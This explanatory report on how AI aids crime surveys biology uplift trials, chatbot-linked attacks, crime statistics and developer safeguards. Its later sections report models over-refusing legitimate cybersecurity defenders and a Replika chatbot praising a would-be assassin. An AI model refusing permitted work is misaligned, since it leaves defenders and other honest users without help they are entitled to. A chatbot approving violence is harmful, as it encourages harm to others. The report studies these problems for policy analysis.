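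AI did not help with one long task for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect that AI would otherwise have helped people find it. Novices with AI were also overconfident, which can lead to weeks of wasted work in a laboratory. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2025, similarly found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet. How much this raises the success rate depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 10% do, the odds ratio implies that about 34% would succeed with AI, and if half do, it implies about 82%.

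### Smaller and less certain gains in the laboratory

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried a harmless three-day procedure. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. An expert helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show how they would have done alone.

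The pilot was more useful for showing how AI advice can fail. In early tests, an AI system that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The version in the final study did not make this mistake, but some users found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For eight weeks, 153 novices came to an equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Their tasks resembled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless stand-ins, and nobody told them how to do the tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off.

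The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Trial | Participants | AI models | Task | Result without AI | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Biology problems on a computer | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct |
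| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | ChatGPT o1 | One harmless laboratory procedure | 1 of 5 finished at first attempt | 3 of 5 finished at first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |

### What "not significant" leaves open

Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices finish without AI, the share who finish with it could be from under 2% to about 17%. The result is consistent with AI lowering the success rate, leaving it unchanged or more than doubling it, but is harder to reconcile with a fivefold increase.

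The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. With AI, 69% of people succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but these results are not independent, because the same people took part in many of the steps and anyone who failed early could not appear in the later ones. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the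 planned comparison.

Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, which are some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain, forecasters would associate it with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The smaller increase in likelihood makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several barriers, as in the earlier example of a four-step fraud.

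### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The simplest explanation for the gap between the computer and laboratory trials is that AI can write an answer for a novice but cannot do the physical work. In support of this, both groups in the large trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

But some of the failures began with mistakes made at the computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the conversations and notebooks of the group with AI. One task began with a choice of materials that participants could work out on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method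 in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate in the practical part was 41%.

The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who identified the right materials may also have been more careful in the practical work. But the models often gave bad advice on a part of the task where they should have been most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect a new trial could find a larger effect. That is plausible, but better written answers did not clearly improve laboratory results in the earlier trial.

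Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. However, people who used AI more were no more likely to keep cells alive. By contrast, AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who consulted it more did better. Keen participants may ask more questions and also work harder, so this does not show that the extra questions helped.

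None of these trials shows how much AI helps people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts could use AI to move into neighbouring fields. They could recognise more of its mistakes than novices could, and they already have some of the manual skill. A METR post (2026) by a researcher who worked on the large trial recommends starting to design studies of experts now, because they will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success in new research is harder to define than success in a known procedure.

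### How developers rate their models

Several developers set thresholds in advance for dangerous biological and chemical abilities. If a model may have reached a threshold, the developer adds safeguards before releasing it, even without proof that the model would help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic took this precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because its trials had found that the model noticeably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, according to Zhang and colleagues. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

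By late 2026, Anthropic was treating its leading models as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns known kinds of weapon, and the higher one concerns new kinds. Anthropic's September system card, a safety report published with a model, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

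OpenAI's recent tests also go beyond advice for beginners. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model had to predict which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments would support. Another measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. In November OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks. Its paper *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests are built around images chosen for scientific papers, so they may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Such tests can show whether a model understands laboratory work, but not whether a novice would succeed with its help.

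Some companies' trials with people remain small. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how well the company's model, Beam, and another model, Kimi K3, help novices write a plan for a dangerous virus. Experts had listed 14 things a workable plan should contain, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices "material" uplift, but acknowledged the small sample and one extreme result. Those two problems are good reasons to doubt a finding of no uplift as well as a finding of uplift. Comparing two AI models also cannot by itself show how much either helps beyond a web search.

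Waiting for firm evidence would be slow. The large laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took dedicated work from four people for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it ran. METR argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because filters can take months to develop. This seems reasonable for a model that runs on the company's computers, where the company can loosen or tighten the filters later. But the filters will sometimes block honest scientists because of a danger nobody has demonstrated.

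### Screening orders for DNA

Some barriers work regardless of which AI model a person has used. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a careful supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. A novice with excellent instructions may therefore be unable to get the DNA they need. Members of an industry consortium have screened orders since 2009, but not every supplier belongs to it.

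Screening software also needs regular updates. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that some screening programs missed. They told the suppliers before publishing, and after an update the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

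Screening is part of a wider strategy to make an attack difficult at several points. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises nine measures proposed by the research organisation RAND, including disrupting access to materials. RAND also treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, since attacks are less attractive if health services can contain them quickly.

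### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Many violent attacks require far less skill than laboratory work, so technical advice may matter less than encouragement. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years. The court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a "girlfriend" on the chatbot app Replika. When he told the chatbot that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

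A search engine would not have offered him that approval. But the chatbot probably did not give him the idea, since prosecutors said he had earlier applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. He was also seriously mentally ill. The case shows that a chatbot can encourage someone who is already planning violence, but it does not show whether he would have stopped without the chatbot.

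In the second case, a serving American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police later said he had asked ChatGPT practical questions while planning the attack, including about explosives. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

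OpenAI had an interest in saying so, and public information can still take hours to find and understand. ChatGPT may have saved Livelsberger that time. However, he was a member of the US Army's special forces, so the case is weak evidence that AI lets an untrained person carry out a bombing.

Police will find chatbot conversations in more investigations simply because more people use chatbots. This increase will not show that AI makes attacks easier, because investigators rarely need to find out whether a plan would have failed without AI, particularly when the attacker is dead.

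### Acting on warning signs

A conversation with a chatbot can also give the company a chance to prevent an attack. Software flags messages about violence, and employees review some of them. The company can then close the account or, if the danger seems serious enough, tell the police. OpenAI reported the Florida man who had written that he would kill his former girlfriend to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty to stalking.

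In another case, OpenAI closed a Canadian teenager's account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Employees considered contacting the police, but the company did not do so because it judged that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. In February 2026 the teenager, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

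OpenAI gave the police information after the attack and later said its revised rules would have required it to report the account. It also discovered that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. Closing an account may therefore do little by itself except make a dangerous person harder to monitor. No one can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack eight months later.

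Reporting more people would also do harm. Novelists write murder scenes and angry people make threats they don't mean, so even an accurate filter would flag many people who will never attack anyone. Police visits can frighten people in a mental health crisis, and sometimes endanger them. Some people might also stop telling chatbots about their violent thoughts, so there would be no warning and no chance for the chatbot to persuade them to seek help.

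## Which of these abilities raise the most concern?

Imitation and automation already hurt the most people, through fake sexual images and fraud. Advice on biology has the worst plausible outcome, an epidemic, but there is little evidence that AI helps people cause one. Concern about trial-and-error search in software rose the most in 2026, because AI became much better at it within a few months.

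The ranking depends on the measure used. By number of victims, sexualised fake images might come first, since Grok posted 1.8 million such images of women in nine days. By money lost, investment fraud would come first, having cost Americans $8.6 billion in 2025. Fake images also rank higher by how much AI adds or how many people can now cause the harm, because fraudsters already did well without AI, while most people could not edit photographs convincingly. Defences also affect the ranking, since a bank can sometimes stop a payment but nobody can recall an image that a whole school has seen.

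### A ranking from 2020

*AI-enabled future crime* (2020), by Caldwell and colleagues at University College London, is an early ranking of such crimes. The team listed 20 crimes from academic papers, news and popular culture, and a few dozen experts discussed them for two days, according to ZDNET's *Evil AI*. Looking 15 years ahead, the experts judged each crime by the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how easy it would be to carry out and how hard it would be to stop. Fake audio and video ranked first, as *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) reports, partly because the researchers expected them to be difficult to detect.

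The way they combined the four criteria affects the result. They rescaled the scores so that the average crime got 0 on each criterion, then placed each crime in a low, medium or high band using the smaller of two sums:

score = min(ease + difficulty of stopping, harm + profit)

Suppose a devastating but difficult crime scores 2 for harm and profit combined, and −1 for how easy it is to commit and how hard it is to stop. A more ordinary crime scores 0.5 on each sum. Adding the two sums would give both crimes a 1. Under the rule Caldwell and colleagues used, the devastating crime gets −1 and the ordinary one 0.5. This suits police preparing for the crimes they will probably see, but it ranks rare catastrophes lower.

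Tailored phishing and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons were also in the high band. Phishing is now the crime that Americans report most often to the FBI. The FBI's statistics have no category for driverless vehicles, but the forecast runs to 2035, so it is too early to call their high rating a mistake.

### Two hundred reported incidents

Researchers at Google instead looked at past misuse. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Faking a real person's likeness was among the most common tactics, and most incidents took little technical skill. Imitation therefore ranked high in both exercises, but news coverage favours it. A fake video of a politician makes a good story, whereas a journalist has no way to see that a thief used AI to write software. The period studied also ended before AI agents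 were widely used.

Public databases of AI incidents have similar problems. Bengio and colleagues found that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, not from surveys of whole populations. Both rely heavily on news reports, so an incident usually counts as AI-related because a journalist described it that way. The databases will include some cases in which a victim mistook an ordinary impostor for a voice clone, but they will miss many more cases because people and companies are often too embarrassed to report being fooled.

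The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm, because a database can list Grok's millions of images as one incident and a single forged receipt as another.

### What two assessments found in 2026

In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues separated harms that are already happening, such as fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, from harms that are uncertain but could be severe, such as biological weapons. They did not rank AI crimes. ASIS International quotes their conclusion that accessible tools have "substantially lowered the barrier" to making harmful fake content at scale.

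They also judged whether AI had contributed to recent trends in several threats. They thought it very likely that AI had contributed to trends in phishing and deepfakes, and likely that it had done so for covert campaigns to influence public opinion. They thought its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably less important than other causes, and they took much the same view of the development of new attack tools. These judgements rest largely on reports by AI developers and security companies.

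The report's conclusion about computer attacks is now partly out of date. It covered evidence published before December 2025, when nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. In the closest case, AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues explained that models lost track during long attacks and could not recover from simple errors. That explanation no longer fits the strongest models, which broke into the Zero Energy test network without help. The technical obstacle to a fully automated attack has largely gone on networks that nobody is watching, although neither that test nor the recent rise in attacks with AI agents proves that a criminal has left an entire attack to AI.

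Europol's full IOCTA assessment for 2026, *The evolving threat landscape*, puts more weight on fraud, which Europol calls the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Fraudsters use AI to personalise messages, and increasingly use voice bots to call people in bulk and pass likely victims to human operators. Europol expects AI agents to raise the threat to unprecedented levels, but found that criminals were only starting to use them.

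The same assessment shows how much fraudsters can do without AI. Europol describes better telecommunications equipment as the main change in how scammers operate. In October 2025, police arrested a Latvian group that ran 40,000 SIM cards in at least 1,200 "SIM boxes", devices that make calls and send texts in bulk. People had used the group's service to create more than 49 million online accounts.

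Europol gives no total for AI-related crime. It relies heavily on reports from national police forces, so it will miss uses of AI that investigators do not notice. It also argues that police need their own AI tools and longer storage of communications data, which gives it some reason to stress the threat.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's internet crime complaint centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as AI-related. The losses in those complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses.

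| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | $3 million | $122 million | 2.4% |

A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI at all, even if nobody used AI. For example, a fraudster may persuade someone to invest in an AI trading program that does not exist. Such offers might partly explain why investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses.

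The label probably misses far more cases than it wrongly includes. The FBI believes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, and someone who receives a well-written message cannot tell whether a model wrote it. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed already used ChatGPT routinely, so AI may have played some part in a large share of investment fraud. People over 60 filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones, perhaps because they encounter less AI or are less likely to recognise it.

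Even a perfect count would not show how much money AI cost people, since some of the scams would have worked without it. The figures also cannot show a trend yet, because the FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024.

The AI label on complaints is almost useless for measuring AI's role in computer break-ins. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none reported a loss. A company whose files are locked usually cannot tell who or what wrote the software. Many companies also report no losses, and the FBI's ransomware figures leave out lost business and repairs.

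### What Verizon could see in company break-ins

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the telecommunications company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 cases in which someone gained unauthorised access to an organisation's data, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon does not say how many involved AI, because investigators rarely find out, so it worked with Anthropic to study 793 people or groups banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity.

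In that study, "AI-assisted" means that someone asked Claude for help with a known method of attack or had Claude carry it out. Some of those requests probably failed, so the figures overstate successful use. They also exclude everyone who used another company's model, ran an open-weight model or went undetected by Anthropic.

The typical attacker sought AI help with 15 methods, and a few sought it with 40 or 50. Most of the methods were old. The typical method already appeared in 55 known hacking tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a method found in one known tool or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale.

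Verizon put fewer than 1% of the offenders in the high or critical risk groups. Anthropic, using nearly the same set of accounts, stressed that the share with medium or high risk had risen to 56%. Anthropic's figure sounds more alarming, but if both used the same ratings, almost all of that 56% must have been in the medium group.

Phishing made up 44% of the methods offenders sought help with to get into a network. But it started 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. The constant share is weak evidence for this, because phishing and other attacks could have increased together. Verizon also leaves out fraud against individuals, where better messages might matter more.

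The share of breaches that began with attackers exploiting software flaws did rise, from 20% to 31%. AI may have helped, but organisations were also falling behind with repairs. The typical organisation had 16 critical flaws to fix, up from 11, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%. CGTN (2026) points out that the data do not cover Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026. Verizon warned that its conclusion about AI might soon be obsolete, and the tests later that year suggest the warning was justified.

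### Comparing the six abilities

The rankings and figures, together with the cases behind them, support a rough comparison:

| Ability | Evidence of real use | Worst plausible case | Barriers that remain | Strength of defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Strong: millions of fake sexual images; top of the 2020 ranking | Severe for each victim; one company lost $25 million | Very few for images; moving the money for fraud | Weak for images; better for calls, if people ring back |
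| Automation | Strong: Europol reports bots that screen victims in bulk | Very many people lose their savings | Accounts to receive the money | Fair: banks can delay payments |
| Drafting code | Strong for people with some skill: 560 banned accounts sought malware | Ransomware stops hospitals from working | Knowing what to ask for and how to repair a failed attack | Good where organisations use basic security |
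| Finding patterns | Thin: good test results, few documented cases | A violent person finds a victim in hiding | Targets who post little; false matches | Weak: people cannot withdraw what others have posted |
| Trial-and-error search | Growing: one probable criminal case, striking tests | One flaw opens thousands of networks | Alert defenders; for chemical weapons, laboratory work | Uneven: organisations fully fixed 26% of critical flaws |
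| Advice | Thin: a few attackers consulted chatbots; no clear gain in the laboratory | An epidemic | Materials, equipment and manual skill | Fair: DNA screening has gaps |

Imitation scores low on defences partly because detection works badly outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which deepfake detectors did about 50% worse on fakes in circulation than on standard tests. In another, people recognised only 21.6% of AI-made videos when given warning labels, up from 10.7% without them.

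The entry for finding patterns may understate the harm, because stalking victims, unlike most fraud victims, may have nothing to report about the method.

Criminals also combine these abilities. An investment scam may use an AI imitation of a celebrity, automated conversations and a fake trading site built with AI-written code. Most official figures would record this as one case of fraud, without showing which ability mattered most.

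### Common harms or rare catastrophes?

People who are most concerned about fraud and fake intimate images can point to current victims. They can also check whether a measure works. For example, requests to alter women's appearance fell sharply after X restricted Grok. Nobody can do the same for a measure against an epidemic that has never happened. If governments give most of their attention to catastrophes, they may neglect harms they know how to reduce, many of which fall on women, children and older people.

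People who put catastrophes first reply that societies can learn from common harms. Banks can refund victims, and legislators can close a gap in the law and check the next year's figures to see whether it helped. An epidemic might kill millions before anyone learned anything from it. Waiting for firm evidence makes sense for fraud, but the first firm evidence of a biological threat might be an attack. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose useless measures if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait.

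A small calculation shows how much depends on a number that nobody knows. Suppose that an epidemic started with AI's help would kill 10 million people. If AI raises the chance of one by 1 in 10,000 each year, the average toll is:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

If AI raises the yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million people by 1 in 10,000, it adds an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If it raises the chance by only 1 in 10 million, it adds an average of one. A toll of 1,000 would justify a great deal of expense and inconvenience, while a toll of one would be hard to distinguish from many ordinary risks. No existing trial is precise enough to tell these two cases apart.

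This part of the dispute is about facts, so better evidence could narrow it. Trials with skilled users would help, as would better information on how many people want to cause mass deaths and what stops them. Whether the two kinds of harm compete for resources is also a factual question. A bank's fraud team and a DNA supplier's screening staff hardly compete with each other, but both kinds of harm may compete for the time of a developer's safety staff and of legislators.

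Other parts are about values. Two people could agree on the figure of 1,000 deaths a year but disagree about whether it outweighs a million people being robbed or humiliated. One may care most about identifiable people who need help today, while the other gives future victims equal weight. They may also disagree about whether ten million deaths at once, which could destroy institutions that survivors depend on, are worse than the same number spread over centuries. The choice of a ranking formula implicitly settles such questions. The minimum rule in the 2020 ranking favours common crimes, and multiplying probability by deaths favours catastrophes.

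The two sides have less to argue about when it comes to attacks on software, because repairing a flaw stops both small and large attacks that rely on it. A criminal could use a flaw like those in PHP to steal card numbers from a small shop, and someone with larger ambitions could use the same flaw to shut down hospitals across a country.

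## Why can developers not simply block the harmful uses?

Developers do block many harmful requests, but most requests don't show what the user will do with the answer. A safeguard strict enough to stop nearly every offender also blocks some teachers, researchers and people who defend computer networks. Developers have therefore begun to check who is asking as well as what they ask, which shuts out honest people who can't prove who they are. Neither measure works well for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

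### The same request from two people

A landlord and a fraudster who has invented a debt could use the same words to ask a model to translate a payment reminder. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". That person might want to fix the vulnerabilities or exploit them, and the model usually can't check whose code it is.

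Anthropic gives examples from family life in the document that describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. A question about the tactics of child predators could come from a worried parent or an abuser. Someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix probably wants to avoid an accident, but the answer could also help someone cause one. Anthropic doesn't treat refusal as automatically safe, because it would deny useful information to the parent and to the person trying to avoid an accident.

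Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether the information is freely available. If one in 100,000 people who ask about household chemicals means harm, answering helps the other 99,999 and gives that one person little more than is printed on the bottle's label. But if one in 100,000 people who ask about a weapon intends to kill thousands, that could be too many for Claude to answer. Anthropic accepts that Claude will then refuse some people who are probably working on vaccines.

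Sometimes the user has no bad intent to detect. Guru and colleagues describe an inexperienced user who accidentally produces working attack software while experimenting with a coding agent. A harmful project can also consist of requests that each look innocent.

### One flag in twelve

As with searches by face, most of an accurate filter's flags can be wrong when few requests are malicious. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

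| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, or about one in twelve.

If the company refuses every flagged request, it turns away more than ten innocent people for each malicious one. That may be acceptable for questions about deadly viruses, but hardly for translations of payment reminders. The company also still answers the 50 malicious requests that the filter missed.

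The company could instead have employees review each flag before acting. At five minutes per flag, this would take about 910 hours for every million requests, and popular chatbots receive far more than a million requests a day. Most of the messages employees read would also come from innocent people, some of whom tell a chatbot things about their health or marriage that they tell nobody else.

A less sensitive filter would flag fewer innocent requests. If it flagged only 0.1% of them and caught 70% of malicious ones, about 41% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 300 malicious requests instead of 50. A second filter, as accurate as the first, could recheck everything the first one flagged. If the two made unrelated mistakes, nine in ten of the remaining flags would be right. In practice, they would often make the same mistakes, because a security teacher's question resembles a malicious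 one.

Several flags on one account are better evidence than a single flag. OpenAI has expanded the context its monitoring covers for users it considers high-risk. This helps detect a harmful project spread over many requests, but also means examining more of what a wrongly suspected user has written.

### Refusals and partial answers

Developers used to train models either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why this worked badly for dual-use questions. A general answer may be harmless even when a detailed one would help an offender, but a model trained only to answer fully or refuse cannot give just the general answer.

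Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of guessing the user's intent. During training, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example, a detailed but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that suggests safe alternatives might also score 1 for safety but 0.6 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

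Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained with the new method gave safer answers to dual-use requests and did about as well on openly malicious ones. But someone must still decide how much detail is too much. OpenAI's test for illicit requests is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. That requires a judgement about uplift, which is hard to measure even in large trials. A general explanation may also be useless to a professional who needs the details.

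Models apply such rules unevenly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on innocent, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same tasks, and found that small changes in wording often changed how they handled the ambiguous versions. A good average score can hide this inconsistency. Two honest people with the same problem may get different answers because they phrased it differently.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often AI models refuse to help defenders. They used 2,390 legitimate requests that students had written while protecting computer networks from professional attackers in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to break into, but none of the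 requests about reading activity logs.

These figures include vague answers and advice to consult a professional, so the share of outright refusals was lower. The models are also old. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. Developers can therefore sometimes reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

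Students who said they were authorised were refused more often than other students (21.8% compared with 11.6%). Their requests may have been riskier, but a further test by Campbell and colleagues suggests that claiming authorisation also contributed to the refusals. Offenders make the same claim, so there is some reason to distrust it, and honest defenders need a way to prove their authorisation outside the conversation.

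### Filters and bans

Developers also run filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers while the model is working. SC Media quotes OpenAI as saying that when activity looks unsafe, the company may block the output, send the request to a less capable model or consider action against the account.

A researcher who doesn't know that a request was switched to a weaker model might mistake a poor answer for the best the company's leading model can do. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request for national security reasons. The notice is fairer to honest users, but it also alerts offenders that a filter flagged the request.

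OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

A company can close an account if it concludes that the user has broken its rules. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude is not available, so they don't measure crime.

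Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, banned users filed about 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 11% of those appealed, up from 3% in the previous half-year. The error rate for all bans is probably below 11%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some wrongly banned users will not have appealed. An offender can also open another account after a ban, as the attacker in Tumbler Ridge did.

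### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also give a new model's riskiest abilities to a few users first, so that defenders can fix flaws before criminals have the same help. When OpenAI announced Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to extend them later to a wider group of approved defenders. By November those defenders could use Astra, but only with the same safeguards as the general public, and OpenAI was still working on giving them the advanced capabilities.

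Releasing a tool to selected partners first mainly disadvantages small organisations. A large software company may be among those partners, while a hospital's two-person computer department has to wait, even though the hospital's systems may have more unrepaired flaws.

Governments have also begun to influence when models are released. DW reported in June 2026 that President Trump had ordered federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The same month, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about their safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026), Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and said this was the only way to comply. Later versions are now available.

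### Proving who you are

Anthropic and OpenAI now relax some safeguards for security professionals who pass a check. The main levels in late 2026, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to its equivalent, Daybreak, describe them, are:

| Level | Who may apply | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Studying malware, responding to break-ins, checking flaws |
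| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and advanced research |

The level of access makes a large difference. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests. With Daybreak Blue it completed 2%, while a special version for Daybreak Red completed 95%. A lone researcher who has passed OpenAI's check is therefore hardly better off than a member of the public for this kind of work.

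Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for a plan and own a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. These rules exclude a 16-year-old training for a cybersecurity competition and a volunteer who maintains free software but has no suitable identity document. Both programmes are for security work, so they don't help a teacher who wants realistic scam messages for a lesson on fraud.

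Organisations face other hurdles. A small testing firm without an established public record can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs two certified testers. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives further reasons for rejecting applicants, including the risk that someone could force them to share their access. Anthropic may therefore reject an honest company because of the country it works in. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

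Approved users give up some privacy, because Anthropic normally keeps their data and has people review automated warnings. Their conversations may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed. Anthropic also says its filters may still block work it has approved. It aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is quick but still a long wait for someone whose network is under attack.

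Identity checks can deter people who fear being caught and help a company exclude known offenders, but they cannot predict what an approved person will do later. Approved accounts may also attract thieves more than ordinary ones, which is why both companies require stronger login security.

### Do safeguards reduce harm?

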